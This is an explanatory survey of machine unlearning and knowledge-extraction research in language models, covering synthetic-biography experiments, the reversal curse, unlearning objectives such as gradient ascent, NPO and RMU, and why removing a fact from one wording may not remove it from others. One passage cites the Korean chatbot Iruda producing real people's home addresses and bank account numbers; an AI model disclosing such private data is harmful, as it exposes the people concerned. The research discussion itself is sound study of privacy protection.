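# Are learning and unlearning symmetric in language models? What knowledge-extraction studies imply for how broadly a fact must be removed

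## Facts, prompts and forget sets

Machine unlearning tries to make a trained model behave as though it had never seen some part of its training data. It began as a response to privacy law, and early work dealt mostly with image classifiers. Researchers now apply it to large language models because these can reproduce names, addresses and whole passages from their training text. Researchers studying how language models learn facts have found that a model that has learned a fact from one wording often cannot produce it when asked in another way. The simplest kind of unlearning is ordinary training in reverse, so one might expect it to be just as narrow, but someone who wants a fact removed usually wants it removed in every wording.

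### How a model learns a text

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Training runs the model over existing text and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the token which really came next gets a higher probability. The probability that the model gives to a whole text is the text's likelihood. Engineers take the logarithm of the likelihood, flip the sign and call the result the loss. For a text of T tokens, Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, write it as

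$$L(x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where θ stands for the weights and $x_{<t}$ for everything that precedes token t. Suppose a model has got as far as "She spent her early years in" and gives "Princeton" a probability of 0.9. That token adds about 0.1 to the loss. At a probability of 0.001 it would add about 6.9. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, moves the weights by many small steps in whichever direction lowers the loss.

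Language models are normally trained in two stages. Pretraining uses a very large general corpus. Fine-tuning then continues on a smaller, more specific set, often question-answer pairs, and may count only the loss on the answer. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), now a standard benchmark for unlearning, fine-tunes models in this way on 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 fictitious authors.

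### One fact, many prompts

A fact here is a triple of subject, relation and object. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach, 2025) uses the same structure but calls the parts source, relation and target. The running example is Anya Briar Forger, one of 100,000 people Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented for Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models*. They used templates to give each person a six-sentence biography. In hers, she was born on October 2, 1996 in Princeton, graduated in communications from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and works for Meta Platforms in Menlo Park. One triple from her biography is (Anya Briar Forger, birth city, Princeton).

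A prompt form is a particular wording, format or direction used to ask for a fact. In the table below, the two completions and the plain question come from the same paper. The reworded, reverse and derived questions come from Part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023), which studies what a model can do with facts it has stored.

| Prompt form | Prompt | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
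| Completion, training wording | The biography's opening sentence, then "She spent her early years in" | Princeton, NJ |
| Completion, new wording | "Anya Briar Forger originated from" | Princeton, NJ |
| Question | "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" | Princeton, NJ |
| Reworded question | "Which city was Anya Briar Forger born in?" | Princeton, NJ |
| Reverse question | "Who was born on October 2, 1996 in Princeton?" | Anya Briar Forger |
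| Derived question | "Was Anya born in a southern city?" | No |

The questions in the last two rows each need more than one fact. The reverse question draws on two triples because it has to include the birth date as well as the city. The 100,000 people share at most about a thousand birth cities, so the city alone would fit a hundred people or more. The derived question requires general knowledge of where Princeton is, in addition to the triple. Her birth date allows simpler derived questions, such as what year she was born or whether she was born in an even month. The list could be extended indefinitely with French translations, true-or-false questions and other forms, so any experiment on prompt forms tests a sample of them.

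Memorization is the ability to complete a training text word for word. The top row of the table is an example, provided the biography contained exactly that sentence. Extraction is the ability to produce the fact in answer to a prompt form that was not in the training data. A model can memorize a fact without being able to extract it. In Allen-Zhu and Li's simplest setup, the model memorized the biographies almost perfectly but answered almost no questions correctly. Their remedy, which they call knowledge augmentation, is to put the same fact into the training data in several wordings, orders or formats. For example, a second biography of Anya might open with the university and use "originated from" for the birthplace.

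Papers use the terms "memorization" and "extraction" differently. Jang and colleagues measure "extraction likelihood" by prompting the model with the opening of a training text and checking how much of the remainder it reproduces, which is memorization in the sense used here. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built on news articles and the Harry Potter books, separates "verbatim memorization" from "knowledge memorization". It tests the latter with questions about the text, so "knowledge memorization" corresponds to extraction here.

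The reach of a learning or unlearning update is the set of prompt forms on which it changes the model's answer. If fine-tuning on a single sentence about Anya changes only the completion of that sentence, its reach is one form.

### From a request to a forget set

Requests for removal often involve privacy or copyright. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives individuals a right to have their data erased, and authors and newspapers have sued over copyrighted text. Jang and colleagues cite the Korean chatbot Iruda, which led to a lawsuit in 2021 after it generated real people's home addresses and bank account numbers. Such a request concerns a person, a book or a fact, but an unlearning algorithm needs texts. The forget set is the set of texts the algorithm uses to compute its update.

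Maini and colleagues divide the practical task into finding the data to forget and then carrying out the unlearning. TOFU covers only the second part, since it supplies the forget set, which contains all the question-answer pairs about 2, 10 or 20 of the invented authors. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, show that the first part can be ambiguous. A request to remove the fact that Paris is the capital of France does not specify whether the model should also stop stating that the Eiffel Tower stands in the capital of France. Even after choosing a text, one must decide which of its tokens to act on. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) allows for this by marking "forget positions", for instance only the answer in a question-answer pair.

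The retain set consists of texts whose content the model should keep. In theory it is all the rest of the training data, but developers often cannot access or store that data. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) describes a common substitute that combines text close in subject to the forget set, such as text about other invented authors, with general text such as Wikipedia articles.

An unlearned model is usually compared with a retain-only model, one trained without the facts to be forgotten. Training such a model from scratch ensures that the forget set has no influence on it, but for a large model this takes far too much compute to repeat for every request. It is feasible in small experiments. For TOFU, whose authors are invented, Maini and colleagues fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model on the retained authors alone. Nobody else has written about the forgotten authors,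 so this copy has no access to them. Real facts appear in many documents, and a model retrained without one of them may well learn the fact from another. Yoon and colleagues would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for removing the influence of a specified set of data, and they regard removing a fact wherever it occurs as a different problem. For Anya, the two problems are the same as long as the forget set includes every text that mentions her.

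A retain-only model is a better target than failure to answer, because a model that never saw data about Anya will sometimes guess correctly. Many of the companies in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies are based in New York, so a model that always guesses New York as someone's work city will be right fairly often. Yoon and colleagues note that a model that refuses every question gets a perfect score on a test of non-disclosure but behaves nothing like a model that never saw the data.

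The comparison with a retain-only model still depends on the prompts used. Yoon and colleagues define approximate unlearning as keeping the distance between the unlearned and retrained models below some tolerance, and they allow that distance to be measured on behaviour over a chosen distribution of prompts. If the prompts are only the questions in the forget set, the two models may look alike even though the unlearned model still completes Anya's biography perfectly. TOFU's main score has a similar limit. It compares the probabilities of several wrong answers with that of a paraphrased correct answer, and a statistical test checks whether the resulting ratios are distributed as they are for the retain-only model. The answer is paraphrased, but the question is still the one the model was trained on.

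Such a test does not measure coverage. Among the prompt forms that could retrieve a fact before its removal, coverage is the share that no longer can. For example, if a model could complete Anya's biography and answer both questions about her birth city but could never answer the reverse question, coverage is calculated over only the completion and the two questions.

### The main unlearning objectives

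Most unlearning methods minimize a weighted sum of a forget loss on the forget set and an ordinary loss on the retain set. They differ mainly in the forget loss.

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by updating the weights to raise the loss on the forget set. Jang and colleagues applied it to language models and reported little damage to the larger ones. But the loss has no upper limit, and Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Negative Preference Optimization* that a model under gradient ascent on the TOFU benchmark soon loses its general abilities and produces gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse.

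Preference-style losses are meant to prevent this. Preference tuning trains a model on pairs of a better and a worse answer; Zhang and colleagues keep only the worse one, which here is the answer to be forgotten, and call the method negative preference optimization, or NPO. Its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by

$$\frac{2p^{\beta}}{p^{\beta} + p_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}},$$

where p is the current probability of the answer, p_ref its probability before unlearning began and β a setting that the developer chooses. The factor starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0 as the answer becomes improbable, so the pressure eases off once a text is mostly forgotten. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, object that comparing each answer with its own starting point wastes effort on answers that the original model barely had. Their variant, SimNPO, drops the reference model and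 works with the answer's probability adjusted for length.

Refusal training teaches the model a new answer without training directly against the old one. Maini and colleagues pair each question in the forget set with one of a hundred versions of "I do not know the answer", then fine-tune the model in the ordinary way on these pairs and the retain set.

In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) fine-tune a model on some data, then subtract the old weights from the new ones to get a task vector. Moving the original weights in the opposite direction weakens whatever the fine-tuning had strengthened. Using a vector built from toxic comments, they cut GPT-2 Large's share of toxic output from 4.8% to 0.8%, with little loss of general fluency.

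Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced representation misdirection, or RMU, in *The WMDP Benchmark* to suppress hazardous knowledge, such as knowledge useful for building weapons. RMU acts on the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes to make a prediction. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes the method as pushing activations on forget-set tokens towards a fixed random vector while keeping those on the retain set close to their original values.

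All of these methods train on particular texts, and none of their losses contains a term for the triple (Anya Briar Forger, birth city, Princeton). Gradient ascent on "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" lowers the probability of "Princeton" after that question, and any effect on the biography or the reverse question is a side effect. When Maini and colleagues introduced TOFU, they warned that an algorithm may change a model's outputs only near one query and so create "a false promise of unlearning".

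Learning also depends on the particular texts used, but often without the side effects. If learning a fact from one text lets the model produce it under only a few prompt forms, does unlearning it on one text remove it from equally few, and would that be enough? It might be enough for a fact that the model was trained on in only one wording and can produce only in that wording. A fact learned from many wordings is harder to remove, because an equally narrow removal would block it under one prompt form and leave it available under the others.

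## Why a fact learned from one phrasing may be memorized but not extractable

The cleanest evidence on how broadly a model learns a fact comes from Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, because Allen-Zhu and Li controlled every sentence about the invented people in their models' training data. Nobody has that control over web text. If a model trained on web text gives the right birthplace for Abraham Lincoln, the answer may come from a biography, or from the same question on a quiz page or in French, and no filter can catch every variant.

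### The test on half the people

A program gave each person a unique full name and drew five attributes at random: a birth date, one of 200 birth cities, one of 300 universities, one of 100 majors and one of 263 employers. A sixth attribute, the work city, is the location of the employer's headquarters. A person's degree gives no clue to their employer, so a model can reliably name the employer only if it has stored it. The program picked one of about fifty templates for each sentence of a biography. In the basic version, each person has a single biography, the sentences always come in the same order, and the model reads that text repeatedly.

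Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model of GPT-2's design, with 124 million weights, from scratch on these biographies alone, for 540 passes over the data. They then fine-tuned it on six questions about each of 50,000 people, such as "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?", and tested it on the same six questions about the other 50,000, counting only exact matches as correct. Fine-tuning teaches the model what the questions look like and what sort of answer to give. The attributes of the people in the test half appear only in their biographies, so a correct answer about one of them has to come from there.

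The model had memorized the biographies. When a sentence reached an attribute, the model predicted the attribute's first token correctly more than 99% of the time. It was also nearly perfect on questions about the people it had been fine-tuned on. On questions about the held-out people it averaged 9.7%, and even that overstates how well it could extract the facts. Birth date, which always comes right after the name, reached 33% and accounts for 5.5 of the 9.7 points. Guessing New York for everyone would already score 13.7% on work city.

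To test whether the model was too small or had trained too briefly, Allen-Zhu and Li repeated the experiment with 682 million weights (nearly 7,000 for every person in the data) and 1,350 passes, but the failure remained. They also tested whether fine-tuning had overwritten the biographies, since training on new data often damages what a model learned earlier. For this they used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains only a small correction to them. Accuracy on the held-out people rose only slightly.

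### Rewording and reordering

What did help was changing the pretraining text. Allen-Zhu and Li kept the model and the training settings fixed and varied only the biographies.

| Biographies in pretraining, per person | Mean question accuracy on held-out people |
|---|---|
| One biography, fixed sentence order | 9.7% |
| One biography, sentences shuffled | 4.4% |
| The same six sentences in five different orders | 70% |
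| Five wordings, fixed sentence order | 41% |
| Five wordings, each with its sentences shuffled | 96.6% |

With the same number of training steps, a model given five biographies per person saw each one about a fifth as often. The gain therefore comes from variety, which repeating one text more often does not replace. Reordering helped more than rewording, with accuracy reaching 70% for five orders of the same sentences and 41% for five wordings in a fixed order. Adding French translations of the biographies brought accuracy to about 40%.

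A single shuffled biography was worse than a single one in the standard order, probably because birth date no longer always appeared next to the name and the other attributes gained too little to make up for it. Shuffling works when the model is trained on the same person's biography in several orders or, as a later experiment in the same paper shows, when it is trained on enough other people's biographies in several orders.

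### Reading the employer off the model's activations

Allen-Zhu and Li used probing to find out how these models differ internally. Probing means training a very simple classifier to predict a piece of information from a model's activations. If such a simple classifier succeeds, the activations already contained the information in an easily usable form.

1. They freeze the pretrained model, apart from a small adjustment to the layer that turns tokens into vectors, and feed it a biography.
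2. They pick out six positions in the text, each the last word before an attribute. In Anya's biography the position for the employer is "at" in "She had a professional role at", and the position for the birth date is "on" in "was born on".
3. At each position they take the vector of 768 numbers that the model's final layer produces, and train a linear classifier to name an attribute from it. With six positions and six attributes this makes 36 separate tasks.
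4. They look at how early in the biography each attribute becomes readable.

By the word "on" in Anya's opening sentence, the model has processed no information about her except her name. If a classifier can predict her employer at that point, the model must have retrieved it from her name. If the classifier succeeds only at "role at", the model needed the text in between.

For the model trained on one biography per person, the classifier predicted the employer correctly about 2% of the time, roughly chance, at every position before the last. At the last position, just before the employer's name, accuracy jumped to almost 100%. For the model trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, accuracy was almost 100% at the first position for all six attributes. Models with less augmentation fell in between. With five wordings in a fixed order, accuracy at the first position was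 44.6% for the birth city but only 5.5% for the employer, consistent with that model's middling 41% accuracy on questions.

Next-token training explains why this happens. By the time the model has to predict Anya's employer, it has read her name, birth date, birth city, university and major. There are 67,200 possible birth dates and 200 birth cities, or more than 13 million combinations for 100,000 people, so date and city together nearly always identify one biography. Predicting the employer correctly lowers the loss whether the model used the name or the other details. The model can therefore complete the biography perfectly using what Allen-Zhu and Li call "flawed logic", in which someone born on that date who went to MIT must work for Meta. It can't use this logic to answer a question that gives only the name.

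Shuffling the sentences removes the clue. If Anya's employer comes second in one biography and fifth in another, only her name always precedes it. Repeating the name helps for a similar reason. When Allen-Zhu and Li replaced every pronoun with the full name and changed nothing else, the classifier predicted the employer correctly at early positions about half the time.

The model still uses neighbouring facts wherever the data make this possible. In one variant, the birth date always came before the birth city, the university before the major, and the employer before the work city, while the three pairs appeared in random order. The classifier then predicted the birth city much better once the model had read the birth date, even though each person had two differently worded biographies. Five biographies per person reduced this dependence but did not eliminate it.

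In another probe, Allen-Zhu and Li gave the model only a person's full name and trained a linear classifier on the final vector. Across sixteen versions of the training data, the classifier's accuracy closely tracked the model's accuracy on questions. This correlation alone would not show that storing facts on the name causes correct answers. But the experimenters set the training data themselves, both accuracies rose as augmentation increased, and the causal explanation accounts for oddities such as the 33% for birth date. A linear classifier can miss information that the model stores nonlinearly. When Allen-Zhu and Li also allowed a small trainable change to the body of the model, however, the early-position scores for the single-biography model did not rise significantly.

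Reading in both directions does not solve the problem either. BERT learns by filling in masked words and can use text on either side of the gap. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a BERT-style model on the same biographies, and it did well on birth dates and majors but poorly on the other attributes, even with augmentation. They think the model links each masked word to whichever visible word predicts it best. For "Bellevue" that is the state abbreviation "WA" next to it, so the link to the person's name stays weak.

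### Two exceptions

The single-biography failure mostly disappears if the model sees questions during pretraining. Allen-Zhu and Li call this mixed training: the model trains from scratch on everyone's biography and, at the same time, on questions about half the people. With one biography per person, it correctly answers 86.6% of questions about the other half, compared with 9.7% when it trains on the same questions after pretraining. When Meta's Llama model wrote the biographies to resemble real ones, mixed training gave 77.7%.

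The accuracy curves show that the model first learns the answers for the people whose questions it sees, which helps it memorize those people's biographies. It memorizes the other people's biographies later, and then its answers about them begin to improve. A question contains a name and a relation but no surrounding biography, so it can only teach the model to link the name to the attribute. The model then seems to store facts the same way for people it knows only from biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li compare the model to a student who prepares from past exam papers and then consults the textbook. Questions supplied 80% of the tokens in the mixture, and a larger share of questions gave better results. For comparison, they note that the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange made up about 2% of Llama's training text.

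The other exception doesn't require training on questions about the people tested. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 people, whom they call celebrities, with five reworded and shuffled biographies each. They pretrained the model on everyone, fine-tuned it on questions about the celebrities only, and tested it on the original people, whose training text was still one shuffled biography each. Accuracy on the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, and from 10.0% to 76.3% with the Llama-written biographies.

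This suggests that not every fact needs its own set of rewordings. When each person has a single biography with its sentences shuffled, the employer sentence comes first for about one person in six. The model never sees the other people's names followed directly by their employers, yet it could name the employer for most of them once celebrities' biographies were added to the training data. A likely explanation is that the model learns a general way of storing facts about people, keyed to their names, and applies it even to people whose own biographies would not have required it. However, replacing the celebrity biographies with text from Wikipedia and books did not help, and the gain shrank when the two groups' biographies differed in format, for example when only the celebrities' sentences were in random order.

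For unlearning, this means that the number of texts mentioning a fact does not show how many different questions can elicit it from the model. If Anya has only one biography in a corpus where many other people are covered extensively, the model may still answer questions about her that appear nowhere in the corpus.

### From small models to large pretrained ones

These models were all small, started from random weights and were trained almost entirely on biographies. A large pretrained model has already learned to answer questions about names from a vast amount of text, so the celebrity experiment suggests that fine-tuning it on a single text might be enough to store a new fact in an extractable form.

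*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) may help explain why the way a model stores facts about one person carries over to other people. The researchers also trained small models from scratch, with 44 million weights, on biographies much like Anya's. Each time a person came up, the program wrote a new biography with the sentences in random order. It held back five wordings of every attribute for testing, so a correct completion at test time could not be a memorized sentence.

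The model learned in three phases. It first quickly learned which attribute values are common. Its loss then plateaued at the level achievable from overall statistics without information about any individual, and the length of this plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. The model began to associate attributes with names only after the plateau.

During the plateau the model builds a circuit in its attention layers, the parts of a transformer that move information between token positions. Attention combines the tokens of a name, the feed-forward layers between the attention layers act as a lookup table that returns what the model has stored under that name, and the last attention layer selects the attribute needed to complete the sentence. Zucchet and colleagues tested how much this circuit matters by training a model to the end of the plateau, then restarting from the same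 initial weights while forcing the new model to use the trained model's attention patterns. The plateau disappeared. Their explanation is that, until the circuit exists, the error signal from a wrongly predicted employer spreads over irrelevant tokens instead of reaching the name. This would also explain the fixed-order biographies, since a model can reduce its loss by tying the employer to almost any of the words before it. In their own comparison, random sentence order was crucial, and some variety of wording was also necessary.

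Once the circuit exists, it works for every person, which partly explains the celebrity effect. When a few people appear far more often than the rest, the model leaves the plateau sooner and can then store facts about the others. Zucchet and colleagues add that the effect may be larger in the earlier experiments, where each non-celebrity had one fixed biography and so could benefit more.

A pretrained model does not easily learn about new people, even though it already has the circuit. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their model on new people, performance on the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, while the model learned very little about the new ones. The attention patterns barely changed, so the damage was in the feed-forward lookup table, where new entries disturbed existing ones. Mixing old biographies into the fine-tuning data only partly helped.

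*Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (Zhang, Heinzerling et al., 2025) comes closest to repeating the half-the-people test on pretrained models. The study used Llama-3.2, Pythia and Qwen-3 models with 2.8 to 4 billion weights, and 10,000 invented people with one fixed-order biography each. One version of each model trained on all the biographies and then on questions about half the people, while the other trained on the same material shuffled together. Both versions stored the biographies, completing at least 88.7% of the attributes correctly, and both answered at least 98.1% of the questions they had trained on. On questions about the held-out half, the mixed version scored more than 38 points higher.

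So starting from a pretrained model does not eliminate the problem. The same comparison gave a gap of 77 points in Allen-Zhu and Li's small models, so pretraining may reduce the problem, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways, including the number of people and the length of training, to confirm this.

Zhang and colleagues trace the gap to the vector that a model forms just before it outputs an answer. After mixed training, this vector is similar whether the model is completing Anya's biography or answering a question about her. They set a similarity threshold below which recall usually fails. For the job attribute in Llama, 76% of held-out people were above the threshold after mixed training, compared with 20% after two-stage training. Zhang and colleagues also found that the two kinds of text push the vector in nearly the same direction throughout mixed training, whereas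 the directions diverge in two-stage training.

That threshold looks neat partly because Zhang and colleagues chose the dimensions for comparing the vectors partly to separate failures from successes. A simpler test in the same paper is stronger evidence. They gave the models either the whole biography up to the job, or only the person's name and the words introducing the job, and checked how well a classifier could name the job. With the shorter prompt, the classifier reached 81.6% of its full-text accuracy after mixed training and 47.8% after two-stage training. This matches Allen-Zhu and Li's finding, in models with more than twenty times as many weights, that a model that has memorized a biography but can't answer questions about it relies on the surrounding text.

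Fine-tuning trains a model on a new fact intensively for a short time. In real pretraining, a fact appears occasionally among billions of unrelated sentences, and the pattern is less stark. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed pretraining the 1- and 7-billion-weight versions of OLMo, an open model, and inserted passages about fictional entities into the training data. Each passage appeared ten times, 100 steps apart, either verbatim or in a new paraphrase each time. After every step, they measured the probability the model gave to the correct ending of a sentence copied from the passage, a reworded version of that sentence, and a sentence that required combining several statements.

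All three probabilities rose after each exposure and fell between exposures. With verbatim repetition, the copied sentence gained the most and the reworded one less, so training on one wording also raised the probability of other wordings, though not as much. With paraphrased passages, the gap between the copied and reworded sentences almost disappeared. Verbatim repetition raised all three probabilities more at first, but the model also forgot faster, and by the end of the run the two methods had reached similar levels.

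These probes are much easier than a question about Anya. The reworded sentence still describes most of the original situation and leaves only the last few words to predict, while a question supplies only a name and a relation. A rise in probability also does not mean the model would give the right answer. Chang and colleagues' results are compatible with a model that recognizes a paraphrased context easily but fails a bare question.

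The most recent work of this kind, *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2026), continued training OLMo-2, a later version of the same model, on 36 real documents. These were research papers, court opinions and medical case reports published after the model's training cutoff. The study used models with 1 to 32 billion weights and compared repeating each document with cycling through the original and nine paraphrases. At small batch sizes, where each training step mixes the documents with little other text, paraphrasing improved recall of stated facts in models with 7 billion weights or more. The advantage shrank as batches grew, and at 256 sequences per batch, repeating the original worked better for the 7- and 13-billion-weight models.

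Lee and colleagues use batch size to reconcile the earlier findings, since Allen-Zhu and Li trained with batches of 96 and found large gains from paraphrasing, while Chang and colleagues used batches of 2,048 and found none. They propose that larger batches include more general text, which keeps the model from overfitting to the repeated document. This may be part of the explanation, but it cannot be all of it. When Allen-Zhu and Li, whose batches otherwise contained only biographies, filled half of the training text with Wikipedia and books, the model still struggled to extract facts about people with one biography. Model size does not explain the difference either. Paraphrasing did slight harm at 1 billion weights in the OLMo-2 experiments, while it raised the 124-million-weight biography model's score from 9.7% to 96.6%. A more plausible reason for the large effect in the biography experiments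 is that they combined rigid text, hundreds of repetitions and a test that supplied only the name.

Lee and colleagues found a larger and steadier benefit from auxiliary views, which retell a document as a blog post, a textbook chapter or a set of questions and answers. They trained the 7-billion-weight OLMo-2 with its original pretraining settings and batches of 1,024. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about stated facts rose from 34.3% before training to 37.2% with the repeated original, 37.5% with paraphrases and 42.3% with auxiliary views alone. However, of the four training conditions, training on auxiliary views alone led the model to assign the lowest probability to the exact words that complete a factual statement. Training on different accounts of the same content made the model better at picking out the right answer, but worse at reproducing the original wording, than training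 on the original did.

None of these gains is large, and using a larger model does not remove the difficulty. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Jiang and colleagues in which a 70-billion-parameter model recalled 62.7% of the facts after further pretraining on elaborately augmented encyclopedia-style documents.

Facts that a pretrained model learned from the web are probably closer to the celebrities' end of the range, because many people have stated them in many orders and settings. A fact added by fine-tuning on one text, as in most unlearning benchmarks, may sit anywhere between that end and Anya's single biography, depending on the batch, the mixture of training data and the variety of the text. For this reason, *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) varies the phrasing of the training texts before attempting any removal. Even a fact stored firmly under a name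 can be extracted only by some prompts. For example, a prompt that gives Anya's birth date and asks who she is does not include the name under which the model stored the date.

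## Why learning in one direction or format does not carry over to another

A question that gives a birth date and asks for the person reverses the order of the fact. Models trained to predict the next token almost always fail such questions unless their training text also stated the fact in that order. Researchers call this the reversal curse. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, on facts about fictitious celebrities. One fact was that Daphne Barrington directed a virtual reality work called "A Journey Through Time".

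### Thirty facts, thirty paraphrases

The training data contained 90 facts, each pairing a name with a description. The name always came first in 30 of them, and the description always came first in another 30. The remaining 30 appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that the model could learn that such facts can be reversed. Each fact had 30 paraphrases per order. Berglund and colleagues then tested the one-directional facts with prompts held out from training and counted only exact matches as correct. They later repeated the test on a small GPT-3 with 100 facts per group and 100 paraphrases of each.

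| Model and data | Order in training | Prompts in the same order | Prompts in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion weights, 30 paraphrases | Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion weights, 30 paraphrases | Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| GPT-3, 350 million weights, 100 paraphrases | Name first | 9.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3, 350 million weights, 100 paraphrases | Description first | 99.9% | 0.0% |

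The name-first scores are lower partly because it is harder to reproduce a long description exactly than a name.

Training can make an answer more likely without making the model produce it, so Berglund and colleagues also looked at probabilities. For facts trained with the name first, they gave the model the description and compared the probabilities it assigned to the correct name and to a random name from the training data. Across twelve runs, three for each of four sizes of GPT-3, none showed a statistically significant difference, and in eleven the correct name was on average slightly less likely than the random one. Training in one order therefore produced no measurable gain in the other. Rewording had a milder effect. When Chang and colleagues trained OLMo on one wording of a passage, the probability of a reworded version also rose, though by less.

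The paraphrases helped the models answer prompts they had never seen in the trained direction, but neither 30 nor 100 of them made any difference in the reverse direction. Varying the wording therefore doesn't remove the need to train in both directions, because it teaches a model to produce the description from the name in new contexts but gives it no practice at producing the name from the description.

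Allen-Zhu and Li found the same failure in models they trained from scratch on their invented biographies, so it is not just a result of fine-tuning on a few dozen facts. The biographies always opened with the person's name. Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned the models on reverse questions about half the people and tested them on the other half. Accuracy was near zero even when the question listed all of a person's attributes and asked only for the first name. Training on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person did not help, although it had been enough for nearly perfect answers to ordinary questions. Mixing questions into pretraining, adding data on 50 times as many people, and using models 5.5 times larger did not help either. The models improved only when Allen-Zhu and Li rewrote the biographies to put some attributes before the name, so the questions no longer reversed the training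 order.

The same thing happens with instructions. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models with 7 to 30 billion weights on rules about how to answer particular questions. Some models saw rules that put the question first, as in "Answer <question> with <answer>". Others saw the answer first, as in "Answer with <answer> when you see <question>". When asked the questions alone, the question-first models gave the prescribed answer more than 80% of the time, and the answer-first models less than 7% of the time. The answer-first models' few successes were probably chance, because the answers were related in meaning to their questions, so a model could sometimes give the right one by repeating a fitting answer from its training.

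### Tom Cruise's mother

The evidence is weaker for real facts, because nobody outside the developer knows how often each order occurs in the training data. Berglund and colleagues asked the 2023 version of GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities, and it named the parent 79% of the time. For the 1,573 pairs it had got right, they then gave it the parent and asked for a child, and it succeeded on 33%. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

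The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the 33% covers only pairs that GPT-4 had already answered correctly in the other direction, and a pair counted as a success if one of ten attempts was right. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about private individuals. That can't fully explain the gap, because Llama models without such training showed a similar one. Allen-Zhu and Li avoided personal information by testing GPT-4 on *Pride and Prejudice*. It could produce the next sentence 65.9% of the time and the preceding sentence 0.8% of the time.

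Berglund and colleagues also cite a study by Grosse and colleagues that estimated how much individual training documents affect a given output in pretrained models of up to 52 billion weights. Documents that mention A before B influenced whether the model produced B after A far more than documents with the order reversed did. This is independent evidence that the effect exists in pretraining as well as in fine-tuning.

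### When the fact is in the prompt

GPT-3 models can reverse a fact when it is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues put statements such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" into the prompt and, after three worked examples, asked for each fact in the other order. The smallest model got 100% right in one direction and 96.7% in the other, and the larger ones got all of them right. When the facts were stored only in its weights, the smallest model scored zero on reversing them.

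*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from controlled experiments on a knowledge graph, a collection of facts stored as triples. The experiments distinguish two possible causes of reversal failure, a poor grasp of inverse relations and the order in which the model saw the facts, and the paper attributes the failure to order. When the training data contained both orders, forward and reverse accuracy were nearly identical.

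A likely reason for the contrast is that a prompt containing the fact includes both names, so the model's attention layers can move information from either one to the position of the answer. When the fact is only in the weights, the model has to retrieve it using the name in the question, and training has prepared only one of the two names to work as a cue.

### Birth dates, birth years and even months

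A question can differ from the training text in ways other than direction. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model could give Anya's full birth date and still fail when asked for only the year. The biographies always used the American date format, with the month and day before the year, and the model had to produce them before it could produce the year. Similarly, if the biographies always named the company before its city, the model answered "Which company and where did Anya Briar Forger work for?" almost perfectly but did much worse when it had to give the city first.

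Questions that required a small step beyond the stored fact were even harder. Allen-Zhu and Li took a model that could state nearly everyone's birth month and major, and fine-tuned it to answer simple questions about those attributes. Some questions used a "luckiness" score, an arbitrary number they assigned to each of the 100 majors. They compared a model that had to answer immediately with one that first wrote out the relevant attribute, for example "Communications". The table gives accuracy on held-out people after fine-tuning on 50,000 others.

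| Question | Guessing | Answering immediately | Writing out the attribute first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the birth month even? | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| What is the major's luckiness score modulo 5? | 20.0% | 31.6% | 99.3% |
| Which of two people has the luckier major? | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |

The 95.3% is less impressive than it looks because the task is only to sort twelve months into two classes. With 10,000 people in the fine-tuning data, the score was only 75.9%. When comparing majors, the model barely beat guessing even with 2.5 million training examples. Fine-tuning on a mixture of immediate and written-out answers did not teach the model to answer well without writing first, since its immediate answers to the two questions about majors scored within a few points of the results in the table.

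GPT-4 showed a similar weakness on real people. Allen-Zhu and Li selected celebrities whose birth dates it gave correctly 99% of the time, then asked it which of two was born earlier. It was right 71.1% of the time for people born between 1900 and 1950, but only 52.3% for those born between 1900 and 1910, close to guessing.

Writing out the attribute works because it moves the fact from the weights into the prompt, where the model can manipulate it easily. GPT-4 can sometimes get around the reversal curse the same way. To find the Bible verse before a given one, it wrote down the given verse's number, subtracted one and recalled the verse with that number. This works because online Bible texts put the numbers both before and after the verses.

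For unlearning, this means that blocking a fact in one prompt form may block it in some other forms but not all. If a model can tell that Anya was born in an even month only by first recalling her birth date from her name, then blocking that recall should also stop it from answering the question about the month. Answering "Who was born on October 2, 1996 in Princeton?" does not require that recall. A model that can answer this question probably learned to do so from separate text, so blocking recall of the date need not affect its answer.

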